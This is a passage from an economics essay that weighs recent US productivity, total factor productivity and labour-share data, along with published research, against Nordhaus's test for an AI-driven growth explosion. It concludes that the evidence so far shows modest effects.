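The Bureau of Labor Statistics' TFP figures stop at 2025, but its labour productivity figures are more recent. Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, according to the Bureau's release of 8 December. The first estimate was 3.6%, and nearly all of the revision came from higher output. Growth over the year to that quarter is a steadier guide, and the Bureau now puts it at 2.4%, up from the 2.1% it first reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

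American labour productivity grew 4.9% in one quarter, but its longer-run growth has so far only returned to the post-war average. It has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has also been uneven across sectors. Manufacturing productivity has grown just 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the latest year, while productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the same year, on a first estimate. If that 5.0% rate survives revision and continues, it will be harder to regard as ordinary growth.

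### Busier workers and machines

The San Francisco Fed corrects its quarterly TFP series for the night-shift problem using a method by the economists Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball. Nobody can directly observe how hard people work or how long machines run, so the method infers both largely from hours per worker. The reasoning is that a firm short of capacity tends to lengthen shifts, push its staff harder and run its equipment longer at the same time.

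These are the results for the year to mid-2026, from the update of 10 August, as annual rates:

| Quarter | TFP | Change in utilization | TFP after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 3.52% | 1.16% | 2.35% |
| 2025, fourth | 1.02% | 0.72% | 0.30% |
| 2026, first | 0.18% | 2.32% | −2.13% |
| 2026, second | −0.34% | 1.85% | −2.19% |
| Whole year | 1.1% | 1.5% | −0.42% |

On these estimates, more intensive use of workers and equipment accounts for more than all of the TFP growth over the year. Technology presumably did not get worse in the first half of 2026, so the negative figures also show how noisy the series is. The bank's quarterly version does not adjust for imperfect competition or the movement of resources between firms, both of which can distort TFP. The August update also predates the strong third quarter. Even so, an AI boom large enough to dominate national productivity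 should have produced positive figures, unless nearly all of its effect came through added capital.

### A statistical test for faster growth

Productivity growth tends to stay fast or slow for years at a time, though the quarterly figures are noisy. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses this pattern to estimate whether a fast period has begun. Its regime-switching model assumes that the economy is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth regime, that the current regime can't be observed directly, and that switches are rare. The model calculates how likely each regime is, given the growth rates in the data.

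A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why the answer changes slowly. Suppose productivity grows an average of 1.5% a year in the low regime and 3% in the high one, and quarterly figures vary around those averages with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Someone who starts with even odds and sees one quarter of 4.9% should raise the probability of the high regime only to 61%. Twelve quarters averaging 3% would raise it to 82%. The bank's model also allows for a switch between regimes partway through and estimates the averages from past data.

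With data up to the end of 2025, the probability of the high-growth regime was about 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity adjusted for utilization. The straightforward interpretation is that workers have been getting more equipment and software, which raises output per hour, but the economy has not become much better at turning its combined inputs into output.

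A similar gap opened around mid-1996, just before a productivity boom that nobody now disputes, as labour productivity began to grow faster than TFP. To see how the boom would have looked at the time, the bank's economists reran the model on data ending in 1997. Both probabilities were rising, and the one based on labour productivity was more optimistic, but neither was conclusive. Economists at the time would have been less certain still, because the rerun used data that statisticians had since revised.

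Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, recalls that the official data released in 1995 and 1996 showed no pickup in labour productivity, although revised data later dated the acceleration to before 1995. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, worked there at the time. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the official numbers because they did not fit the surge in spending on computers. He looked at individual industries instead, and found retailers using software to reduce their stocks and hauliers using satellite navigation to make fewer empty journeys. The Fed held off raising interest rates, and fast growth followed. Daly notes that deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices also helped.

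The 1990s show that a real boom can look ambiguous for its first few years, but not how often an ambiguous start leads to a boom. To estimate that, the bank would need to rerun its model at other moments too, including ones such as 2009 and 2010, when productivity jumped after a recession and then grew slowly for a decade. The model's high-growth regime is an average of the good periods in recent American history, so even a 100% probability of being in that regime would mean a return to something like the late 1990s, when productivity growth was far below anything in Nordhaus's explosive scenario.

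### AI, or fewer idle workers?

The argument that AI has already raised national productivity relies heavily on the idea of a J-curve. A new general-purpose technology such as electricity or computing benefits firms only after they have redesigned their work around it, which takes time and money. Statisticians count a new server as investment but mostly do not count the months that staff spend working out how to use it.

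Suppose firms on the island move some of their staff from making goods to reorganising the business, and the island's output falls from $100 million to $98 million. Hours are unchanged, so measured productivity drops 2%, even though the workers are producing something valuable. A few years later the reorganisation raises output to $106 million. Measured productivity now jumps, but this overstates the improvement because the figures leave out the earlier work that made it possible. Over time, measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve, dipping before it climbs.

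Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, thinks US productivity has begun to grow faster. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the evidence he gave in February 2026. Officials had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP was still growing at a healthy pace. More output from barely more workers implies higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson estimated productivity growth of 2.7% for 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He described this as a move from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", but said several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm it.

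The official figure for 2025, published a month later, was 2.2%. That is still well above the previous decade's average but below the 3.0% of 2024, which weakens the claim that 2025 was the year of take-off. Growth of 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 fits Brynjolfsson's view better, since the faster pace has lasted.

The J-curve is hard to test with productivity data alone, because slow growth fits its investment phase and fast growth fits its harvest phase. An independent measure of how much firms have spent on reorganisation would help. In the same month, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" and that a J-curve might or might not explain this.

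Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics pointed out that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Earlier job cuts probably reversed excessive hiring during the pandemic, but the cuts continued after the industry had started to boom. Brown concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth, which may well be right for programmers. But the industry's size limits its effect on the whole economy. If it produced a tenth of national output, its productivity growth would have to rise by ten percentage points to add one point to the national rate.

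A rival explanation is that firms have shed workers they did not need. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the economist Philip Luck argues that many firms kept surplus staff in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. In his account, output per hour rose without any new technology as firms let these workers go or did not replace those who left.

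The national figures are consistent with this. Labour productivity grew 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% a year after 2022. Output growth barely changed between the two periods, but growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 points. With labour at 60% of costs, that slowdown alone adds about 0.8 points to measured total factor productivity growth. If the missing hours were idle, losing them did not reduce output, so the 0.8 points do not represent technical progress.

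Luck's better evidence comes from comparing industries. He took six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut their hours growth most after 2022 or where productivity accelerated up to 2024. A measure of surplus staff in 2021 did predict those cuts, and still did when he put it in the same regression as each AI measure.

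This is good evidence that AI did not drive the pickup before 2025. The industry data stop in 2024, so they provide little evidence about the period when Brynjolfsson thinks the productivity gains from AI began to appear. Luck claims only to rule out effects large enough to change the productivity of whole industries by 2024.

Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. Luck contrasts the present with 1995–2000, when output grew about 5% a year and productivity rose too, and finds it closer to the recovery from the 2009 recession, when firms produced more with fewer staff. But output can grow slowly simply because few new workers are available. Labour productivity grew 2.2% a year in both 1990–2000 and 2019–2025, and TFP growth was also about the same. Most of the difference in output growth came from hours worked, which grew 1.7% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% recently. This comparison slightly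 favours the present, because the 1990s average includes the slow years before the boom. Luck also writes that hours are now falling, but the Bureau's figures show they rose 0.4% in 2025 and 0.2% over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

He cites the utilization-adjusted TFP series as independent support, since it grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The series is not completely independent, because surplus workers don't have enough to do, and a measure of effort should pick up at least part of the change when they leave.

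Cutting surplus staff can also raise productivity growth only temporarily, because a firm can shed the same idle worker only once. Productivity growth after 2022 was about 1.1 percentage points a year higher than in 2013–2019, which adds up to roughly 3.3% over three years. If surplus staff were the whole explanation, about 3% of all hours in 2022 must have been unnecessary, which is conceivable after a pandemic. Each further year at the same pace requires about another 1%, which makes the explanation less convincing. In the strong quarter in late 2026, output jumped while hours were unchanged, which also does not look much like firms trimming their payrolls.

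The dispute matters for the federal budget because the Congressional Budget Office began to assume in February 2026 that AI would raise productivity. Luck estimates that if the recent pickup proves temporary, the government might have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than it expects. The dispute matters less for the singularity hypothesis, because it is over one percentage point of growth a year. Even if AI caused all of that, labour productivity would still be growing at close to its average since 1947.

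### Output that GDP leaves out

Productivity might be growing much faster than the official figures show if they miss much of what computing provides. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist when Nordhaus was writing, argued that this was happening. Statisticians may add a new product, such as the smartphone, to their price indexes only after its price has fallen a long way, and they may miss improvements from one model to the next. Many of the things a phone does, such as showing a map, cost nothing to use, so they add nothing directly to GDP.

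According to Nordhaus's 2017 revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit quality adjustment for mobile phones as of 2016. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and replaced a separate camera costing $100 to $200, and people worldwide were taking about 20 times as many photographs. Nordhaus valued the gain at roughly $25 billion a year, about a tenth of what American consumers spent on phones, phone service and internet access. He also cited economist Jerry Hausman's estimate that the late inclusion of mobile phones had biased the telecommunications price index by about two percentage points a year. An error of that size would have hidden only about 0.05 percentage points a year of growth in total consumption over the last decade, because communications are a small part of household spending.

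Nordhaus also argued that most errors of this kind cannot affect national productivity, because businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002 and consumers bought 23%. If an airline's new booking system is better than the statistics record, the benefit is still measured when the airline carries more passengers with the same staff. This is correct for services that a firm uses up within the year, but less clear for computers and software that firms keep, because those count as investment, which is part of GDP. If statisticians understate improvements in these goods, they understate growth in both output and capital. The first error lowers measured TFP growth and the second raises it, so they partly offset each other.

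Nordhaus calculated an upper limit for the effect of mismeasured consumer products, but his working paper contains an arithmetic error. Consumer purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP. He wrote that if statisticians underestimated productivity growth in those products by 10% a year, they would underestimate national productivity growth by 0.025% a year. The correct figure is 10% of 2.5%, or 0.25%, which is ten times as much. The 2017 revision repeats the error. Nordhaus concluded that the effect "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. With the correct figure, it could account for about a third of the 0.7-point fall in TFP growth between 2000–2007 and 2007–2019, provided the mismeasurement started only around 2007. If it had always been there, it would have lowered measured growth in both periods and would explain none of the slowdown.

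Another calculation in the 2015 paper values free internet services by the time people spend on them. Nordhaus assumed that 245 million adults each spent 1.5 hours a day online, a third of it for personal purposes. He valued the time at $18 an hour and assumed that it replaced activities worth half as much, for a net gain of $9 an hour. He gave the total as slightly above $135 billion a year, or 0.7% of GDP. His assumptions actually give about three times that:

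0.5 hours × $9 × 365 days × 245 million people ≈ $402 billion

Nordhaus may have applied the one-third share for personal use twice, since $134 billion is a third of $402 billion. The corrected total is about 2.2% of GDP. Spread over the 20 years from 1995, as in the paper, it would add about 0.11 points a year to productivity growth instead of 0.04. He left the calculation out of the 2017 revision.

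Others think the output missing from GDP is more important. The Philadelphia Fed's *Economic Growth and Inflation* summarises work by the economist Leonard Nakamura, who argues that GDP omits free consumer services and much of the value of scientific advances such as gene sequencing, and that the omission has grown over the past two decades. If he is right, real growth has been higher and inflation lower than reported.

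Brynjolfsson and several colleagues have developed a measure of part of the gap, called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits). It relies on reservation prices, the lowest prices at which people would give up a product (Brynjolfsson, 2025). The researchers estimate these with large online experiments that offer people money to go without a service. Participants may actually lose the service, so they have a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then calculate a lower bound on how much a new or free product adds to real growth.

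A free service can provide a large benefit every year but adds to growth only when that benefit increases. Suppose 10,000 islanders start using a free map service, and each would have to be paid $200 a year to give it up. The service is worth $2 million a year, so it raises the island's $100 million economy by 2% in the year it arrives. If people value it just as much the following year, it adds nothing to that year's growth. Free services can raise the growth rate year after year only if new services, or improvements to existing ones, add a larger dollar value each year.

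Earlier inventions also had unmeasured benefits. Robert Gordon argued that electricity, indoor plumbing, anaesthetics and antibiotics were worth far more than their prices, and more than information technology has been. Correcting the figures for the whole twentieth century could therefore make recent growth look slower by comparison. Nordhaus objected to counting such benefits at all. The value of water compared with having none is the value of staying alive, so a national account that included the full benefit of every necessity would contain several infinite values. GDP-B partly avoids this problem by concentrating on new products, which people lived without until recently.

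By a rough estimate using Nordhaus's corrected figures, adding 0.25 points for consumer technology and 0.11 points for free services would raise TFP growth in 2019–2025 from 1.0% a year to just under 1.4%. That would be a substantial revision for national accounts, but the missing output would have to be nearly 50 times as large for the economy to be growing 20% a year without this appearing in the statistics.

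## Capital's share of income

Capital's share of income is largely free of the measurement errors that affect productivity. Nordhaus also thought it a cleaner test because fewer things can raise it. Better schooling or a recovery from recession can speed up productivity growth without changing how income is divided between workers and owners. Productivity grew fast in the 1950s, for instance, while workers' share of American income rose slightly.

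In 2015, capital's share of income was one of only two indicators that tested positive for rapid information-driven growth. The share has since risen to a record, but it is hard to tell whether computers contributed to the rise.

### What the share stands for

The α in the growth equation is an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises 1%. Nobody can observe it directly, so Nordhaus used capital's share of income, and noted that the two are equal only under competition. Suppose 1% more machinery on the island would raise output by 0.4%, or $400,000. Firms that compete for machinery will pay up to $400,000 for that extra 1%, so all the machinery earns about $40 million, or 40% of output.

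The two numbers separate when firms can charge more than their products cost to make. If μ is the markup (price divided by the cost of making one more unit) and returns to scale are constant, then

labour share = (1 − α)/μ

If every firm on the island charges 10% above cost, the $100 million of output costs about $90.9 million to make. Workers receive 60% of that, or $54.5 million. Owners of machinery receive a normal return of $36.4 million, and the other $9.1 million is pure profit. Statisticians who calculate capital's share by subtracting wages from output will report 45.5% instead of 40%. Under Nordhaus's tests, this looks like progress towards a singularity, although machines are no more productive than before.

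### How the choice of measure changes the level

Published figures for labour's share of American income differ by more than ten percentage points, mostly because they divide by different totals.

| Measure | Period | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits, whole economy, before depreciation | 3rd quarter 2026 | 49.6% |
| Nonfarm business, with an estimate for the self-employed | 3rd quarter 2026 | 52.7% |
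| Private nonfarm business, excluding taxes on production and imports | 2022 | about 61% |
| Employees' pay and benefits, whole economy, after depreciation | 3rd quarter 2025 | 61.5% |

The 52.7% figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and is the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. The whole-economy figure comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which measures employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income, the sum of all incomes earned in production. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, a page on the St. Louis Fed's data service, lists the bureau's annual figure for 2025 as 50.9%. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports the bureau's figure for the third quarter of 2026 as 49.6%.

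Nordhaus preferred the nonfarm business measure. The national accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and this notional rent counts as capital income in the whole-economy figure. The business measure excludes it, along with income from government capital.

The income of the self-employed is harder to classify, because a shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop. Suppose a neighbouring island also produces $100 million. Employees earn $54 million, self-employed shopkeepers earn $10 million, and owners of other businesses get the rest. Labour's share is 54% if the shopkeepers' income all counts as capital income and 64% if it all counts as pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits the self-employed with the hourly pay of employees. If shopkeepers work one hour for every nine that employees work, this method counts $6 million of their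 income as pay, which makes labour's share 60%.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis's compensation figure leaves out the labour income of the self-employed, which distorts long comparisons. According to FRED, compensation was 49.5% of gross domestic income in 1929, 58.4% in 1970 and 56.6% in 2000. Part of the early rise happened because farmers and shopkeepers became employees, so a return to the 1929 level would not necessarily put workers back in the position they were in then. The Penn World Table, an international database that includes an estimate for the self-employed, puts labour's share in 1950 at 62.8% (FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*), compared with 53.0% in the bureau's series.

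Depreciation makes an even bigger difference. Gross income includes the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment. Excluding that money, compensation was 61.5% of national income in the third quarter of 2025, calculated from dollar figures in the Federal Reserve (2026) financial accounts. The gap between the gross and net shares grows as firms buy more computers, because servers last only a few years. Between 2022 and 2024, workers' share rose 0.2 points before subtracting depreciation and 0.7 points after, in figures that predate the latest revision. Nordhaus's test should use the gross share, because output in his model includes the machines that replace old ones, but the net share better shows whether owners are getting richer at workers' expense.

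Sales taxes and customs duties also affect the measured labour share. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken points out that the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes them in the total by which it divides workers' pay. Producers never receive this money, so it belongs to neither capital nor labour. When a government raises tariffs, the published labour share falls even if firms divide their income as before. If such taxes rise by 1% of output, a labour share of 53% drops by about half a percentage point.

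Capital's share, when defined as all income except pay, includes a good deal that owners of capital do not receive. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes this point about the second quarter of 2026, when wages were 41.5% of gross domestic income and benefits another 8.9%. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects on similar grounds to news stories that treat every fall in the wage share as a gain for shareholders. Nordhaus acknowledged that his capital share included depreciation, mineral royalties, proprietors' earnings and some labour income, and said his estimate of its rise was probably an upper bound.

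### The trend since 2000, and when it reaches 80%

Labour's share of nonfarm business output peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was still 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). It then fell for a decade, and since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%.

Nordhaus's data ran to 2013, so they included the steep part of this fall. He fitted trend lines with a break in 2000 and reported that capital's share had since risen by close to half a percentage point a year, with coefficients of 0.42 for nonfarm business and 0.47 for the whole economy. If these measure the change in slope at the break, as is usual in such a regression, the nonfarm share rose by only 0.32 points a year after 2000, because its earlier trend was −0.10. He calculated that at 0.47 points a year, capital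 would reach 80% of income around 2100, give or take 20 years. In his simulation, that level goes with 20% growth.

For several years after 2013 his trend failed. Employees' share of gross domestic income rose from 52.3% in 2013 to 53.3% in 2019, when his line implied a fall of nearly three points. It began to fall again after the pandemic. Any new extrapolation therefore depends heavily on the years behind it:

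| Measure and period | Rise in capital's share, points a year | Year it reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business, 2000 to 3rd quarter 2026 | 0.42 | about 2104 |
| Nonfarm business, early 2025 to 3rd quarter 2026 | 1.7 | about 2045 |
| Whole economy, 2000 to 2025 | 0.23 | about 2160 |
| Whole economy, 2013 to 2025 | 0.12 | about 2290 |

The first row, which starts from today's capital share of 47.3%, is close to Nordhaus's 2015 result. The agreement is partly luck, because the pace was fast, then zero or negative, then fast again.

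Revisions make the second row especially unreliable. In June, Scheid (2026) reported a labour share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, down from 55.3% a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later lowered the 2026 figure to 53.7%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has cut its figure for 2024 from 51.9% to 51.4%. Each revision is about as large as one year's change in Nordhaus's trend. The starting figure for 2000 also comes from a 2017 Bureau of Labor Statistics page, so it is not strictly comparable with today's series.

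### Why a straight line is the wrong shape

Capital's share cannot rise by 0.42 points a year indefinitely, because it would pass 100% in the 2150s. The growth model instead implies that, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, the logarithm of the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises by 0.2 times the growth of effective capital per worker, since (1.25 − 1)/1.25 = 0.2.

If capital's share of income rises from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's share to labor's rises sixfold, from 40/60 (0.67) to 80/20 (4). This ratio is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power 0.2, so effective capital per worker has to grow by a factor of 6⁵, or about 7,800.

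The table shows capital's share for two steady growth rates and for Nordhaus's model, with capital improving 10% a year, a saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and annual output starting at 40% of the capital stock.

| Years from start | Effective capital per worker grows 2.3% a year | Grows 10% a year | Nordhaus's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 41% | 45% | 47% |
| 20 | 42% | 50% | 55% |
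| 30 | 43% | 55% | 64% |
| 40 | 44% | 60% | 74% |
| Time to reach 80% | about 390 years | about 90 years | about 46 years |

In the model, capital's share of income rises a little faster each decade because a richer economy builds more machines. The path isn't sharply curved over this range, so ignoring the curve is only a small part of the error in a straight-line projection. The larger error is assuming that the rate of increase depends only on time, when it depends on how fast capital accumulates and improves.

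The 2.3% column is close to the growth of capital input per hour in American business in 2025. At that rate, and with an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share should now be rising by just over 0.1 percentage points a year, a quarter of its average pace since 2000. For this mechanism to explain the whole rise since 2000, effective capital per hour would have to have grown almost 9% a year, and official statisticians would have to have missed most of that growth. Alternatively, the elasticity would have to be about 4, far above nearly all estimates.

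In the model, output is growing about 7% a year by the time capital's share reaches 47%, roughly the current level of the nonfarm measure. Actual nonfarm business output grew 2.6% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. An economy can therefore have a high capital share while growing much more slowly than in the model, which is a reason to look for other causes of the current high share.

### Other explanations for the fall in labour's share

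In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), Matthew Rognlie separated housing from other capital and found that the long-run rise in America's net capital share since 1948 came entirely from housing. Rents rise when people compete for scarce land in successful cities, which has nothing to do with how well machines replace workers. This is a serious objection to reading the whole-economy figure as a sign of a singularity. But it cannot explain much of the fall to 52.7%, because the business measure excludes owner-occupied homes.

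Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the fall in the headline measure to the way statisticians estimate the earnings of the self-employed. They favoured offshoring as the explanation for the rest. If an American firm moves assembly work to Mexico and keeps design and automated production at home, its remaining American operations use less labour per dollar of output, so labour's share falls even though no machine has replaced a worker. Across industries, they found that the payroll share fell most where competition from imports grew most. Applied to the whole economy, this relationship would account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points by which the payroll share fell over 25 years.

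That calculation assumes that a pattern across industries also holds for the whole country. Industry shares can also mislead, for example when a firm rents cloud computing and so shifts capital income into another industry. Offshoring also explains the fall in labour's share in the 2000s better than in the 2020s. Imports have not grown relative to GDP since the early 2010s, yet labour's share has fallen to new lows. For goods that cross several borders, capital's income along the whole supply chain would be a better test than its share in any one country.

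Cheaper investment goods are the explanation closest to Nordhaus's mechanism. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) found that labour's share of corporate income worldwide had fallen about five percentage points since 1975, from roughly 64%. Over the same period, investment goods became about 25% cheaper relative to consumer goods, largely because of computers. They estimated their elasticity of 1.25 by comparing countries, and labour's share fell further where investment goods got cheaper faster.

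In a rough calculation with an elasticity of 1.25, a 25% fall in the cost of capital relative to output multiplies capital's share by (1/0.75)^0.25, or 1.075. This raises a share of 36% to 38.7%, which accounts for 2.7 of the five points. Karabarbounis and Neiman likewise attributed about half the decline in labour's share to cheaper capital. If they are right, computing was already moving income towards capital before modern AI existed, but only by 2.7 points in more than three decades.

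Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, proposed that the decline in labor's share of American income results from accounting. Statisticians once treated spending on software and research as a running cost. The Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count software as investment in 1999, and research and development in 2013, and applied the new rules to earlier years.

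Suppose programmers on the island earn $5 million of the $60 million wage bill for writing software that their own employers use. Under the old rules, output is $100 million and labour's share is 60%. The new rules also count the software as a product, so output is $105 million. Wages are still $60 million, so labour's share falls to 57% and capital's rises to 43%, although everyone receives the same money. The adjustment grows as firms write more of their own software. Koh and colleagues found that without this adjustment, the American labour share had no downward trend.

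This matters for Nordhaus's test because the extra capital income comes from software and research, which count as information capital, and the hypothesis predicts that information capital's share of income will rise. However, statisticians credit the whole return on intellectual property to capital, even though some of it goes to employees through shares and options, or to founders who accepted low salaries. The adjustment therefore shows that firms are investing more in software and research, but it is much weaker evidence that software is replacing workers.

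Market power is the remaining candidate explanation. David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that labour's share within industries fell mainly because sales moved towards large, very profitable firms that spend little of their revenue on wages. Labour's share hardly changed at the typical firm. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average markup at listed American firms rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016.

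The second estimate is probably too high to apply to the whole economy. By the formula above, a rise in μ from 1.21 to 1.61 would cut labour's share by a quarter if technology stayed the same. Labour's share of nonfarm business output averaged 62.4% in the 1980s, according to Scheid, so it would have fallen to about 47%, but it has averaged 55.5% since 2020. Part of the measured rise in markups may reflect higher overheads, such as software and marketing, which De Loecker and colleagues leave out of marginal cost.

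In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, Simcha Barkai (2020) tried to separate profit from the return on capital. He multiplied the value of firms' capital by the return investors would have required, and found that this cost of capital had fallen as a share of output, along with labour's share, while the share of pure profit had risen. If machines had been replacing workers, the share paid for machines should have risen. The result is sensitive to the required rate of return, which fell with interest rates and can't be observed directly. But it is the strongest evidence against explaining the decline in labour's share before 2015 by substitution of machines for workers, because it separates payments for capital, which the theory is about, from profit.

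These explanations cannot all account for as much of the decline in labor's share as their proponents estimate. By those estimates, Koh and colleagues' explanation accounts for the entire American decline, offshoring explains most of the decline in one American measure, and cheaper investment goods explain half of the global decline. Some of the explanations overlap, since a firm may be dominant because it has better software. None was designed to explain the fall since 2020.

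### Estimates of the elasticity

The test depends on the elasticity being above one, but most published estimates are below one. Economists usually estimate the elasticity by comparing firms, regions, countries or years with different wages relative to the cost of capital, and measuring how much capital per worker rises with relative wages.

*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity of substitution for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. After adjusting for publication bias and for two choices of method that tend to raise the result, it arrived at 0.3.

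Publication bias is a particular danger here because a negative elasticity makes no economic sense. If the true value is 0.3, an imprecise study may be as likely to produce an estimate of −0.4 as 1.0. Researchers tend to discard the first result and publish the second, so the average of published estimates is too high. Gechert and colleagues attribute at least half of the difference between 0.9 and 0.3 to this bias.

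Andrew Glover and Jacob Short (2020) challenged Karabarbounis and Neiman's elasticity estimate of 1.25 in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?* They argued that a firm's cost of using capital depends on interest rates as well as the price of machines, and that interest rates vary with how fast a country's consumption grows. After accounting for this, they estimated a cross-country elasticity near or below one.

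The prediction depends heavily on these differences. The next table shows how a tenfold rise in effective capital per worker would change capital's share from today's 47.3%, with all else equal.

| Elasticity | Where the value comes from | Capital's share after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Gechert and colleagues, adjusted | 0.4% |
| 0.45 | Knoblach and colleagues, low end | 5% |
| 0.87 | Knoblach and colleagues, high end | 39% |
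| 1 | Dividing line | 47% |
| 1.25 | Karabarbounis and Neiman | 59% |

With an elasticity of 0.3, cheap capital nearly eliminates capital's share of income. Capital per worker has grown many times over since the nineteenth century without such a fall, so if the elasticity is that low, something else must have kept the share up. Technical change that makes workers more productive would do this, because the share depends on capital relative to effective labour. The steady transfer of tasks from people to machines, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, would also do it.

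Rognlie pointed out that the elasticity net of depreciation equals the gross elasticity multiplied by the ratio of capital's net share to its gross share. That ratio is roughly 0.8 in the American figures, so a gross elasticity of 1.25 corresponds to a net elasticity of about 1.0. Cheap computing could therefore raise the gross share in Nordhaus's test for a while without raising computer owners' share of net income, because they would spend the extra income on replacements. In a full explosion the distinction would disappear, since output would be far larger than depreciation.

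All these estimates describe past machinery. They are good evidence that the average machine of the twentieth century did not set off Nordhaus's mechanism, but weak evidence about AI. We can learn little from a study of steelworks or lorries about software that can do a clerk's whole job, and information capital may substitute for labour more easily than capital as a whole does.

### How much of the recent fall is due to AI

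Prakken thinks AI should eventually lower labour's share for this reason. AI agents are near-perfect substitutes for some workers and are getting cheaper fast, so he calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" of their adoption. In his corrected series, which leaves out taxes on production and imports, labour's share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, but it did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026 (Haver Analytics). If his correction is right, the record lows of early 2026 in the official series were due more to customs duties than to AI.

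His data end before the official share fell another full point between the first and third quarters of 2026. Corporate profits rose by $384.0 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter and $206.0 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The two increases together equal about 1.8% of gross domestic income. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations were 18.7% higher than a year earlier, while labour costs per unit were 0.8% lower (Bureau of Labor Statistics).

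Gradual replacement of workers by machines would be unlikely to shift that much income in six months. At least part of the shift more likely came from prices rising before wages caught up. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that pay had been flat or slightly down in real terms after a spring and summer of oil-driven inflation. He also thinks the productivity gains behind the split between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. Some of the new profits may come from selling chips and computing capacity to other firms, which would connect them with AI through a surge in investment rather than the replacement of workers.

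Scheid attributes part of the low labour share to AI adoption but doesn't estimate how much. More careful work finds small effects. Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini (2025), in *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions*, studied regional data going back to 2000 and found that each doubling of AI patenting in a region was associated with a 0.5% to 1.6% lower labour share. For a labour share of 52%, that is about 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. Patents show where firms invent AI, which is not always where other firms use it, and most of the period studied came before large language models.

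Simulations give larger effects because they assume a larger AI sector. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers labour's share only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above one, and the model's figures imply an elasticity of about 2. A 10% increase in the stock of AI then raises output by 1.4% and wages by 0.35%, so workers are better off even though their share of income falls by 1%, from 53% to about 52.5%. AI in this model already earns about a fifth of the combined income of workers and AI, far more than it does today.

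The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how quickly labour's share could fall from a realistic starting point. Suppose AI earns 1% of that combined income, the elasticity is 2 and the share of ordinary capital stays fixed at a third. One doubling of the AI stock would lower labour's share by less than 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from revisions to the data. Five doublings would lower it by almost three points. They would take just over four years if the AI stock grew at the recent pace for AI chips, doubling about every ten months.

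## Computers, software and data centres in the capital stock

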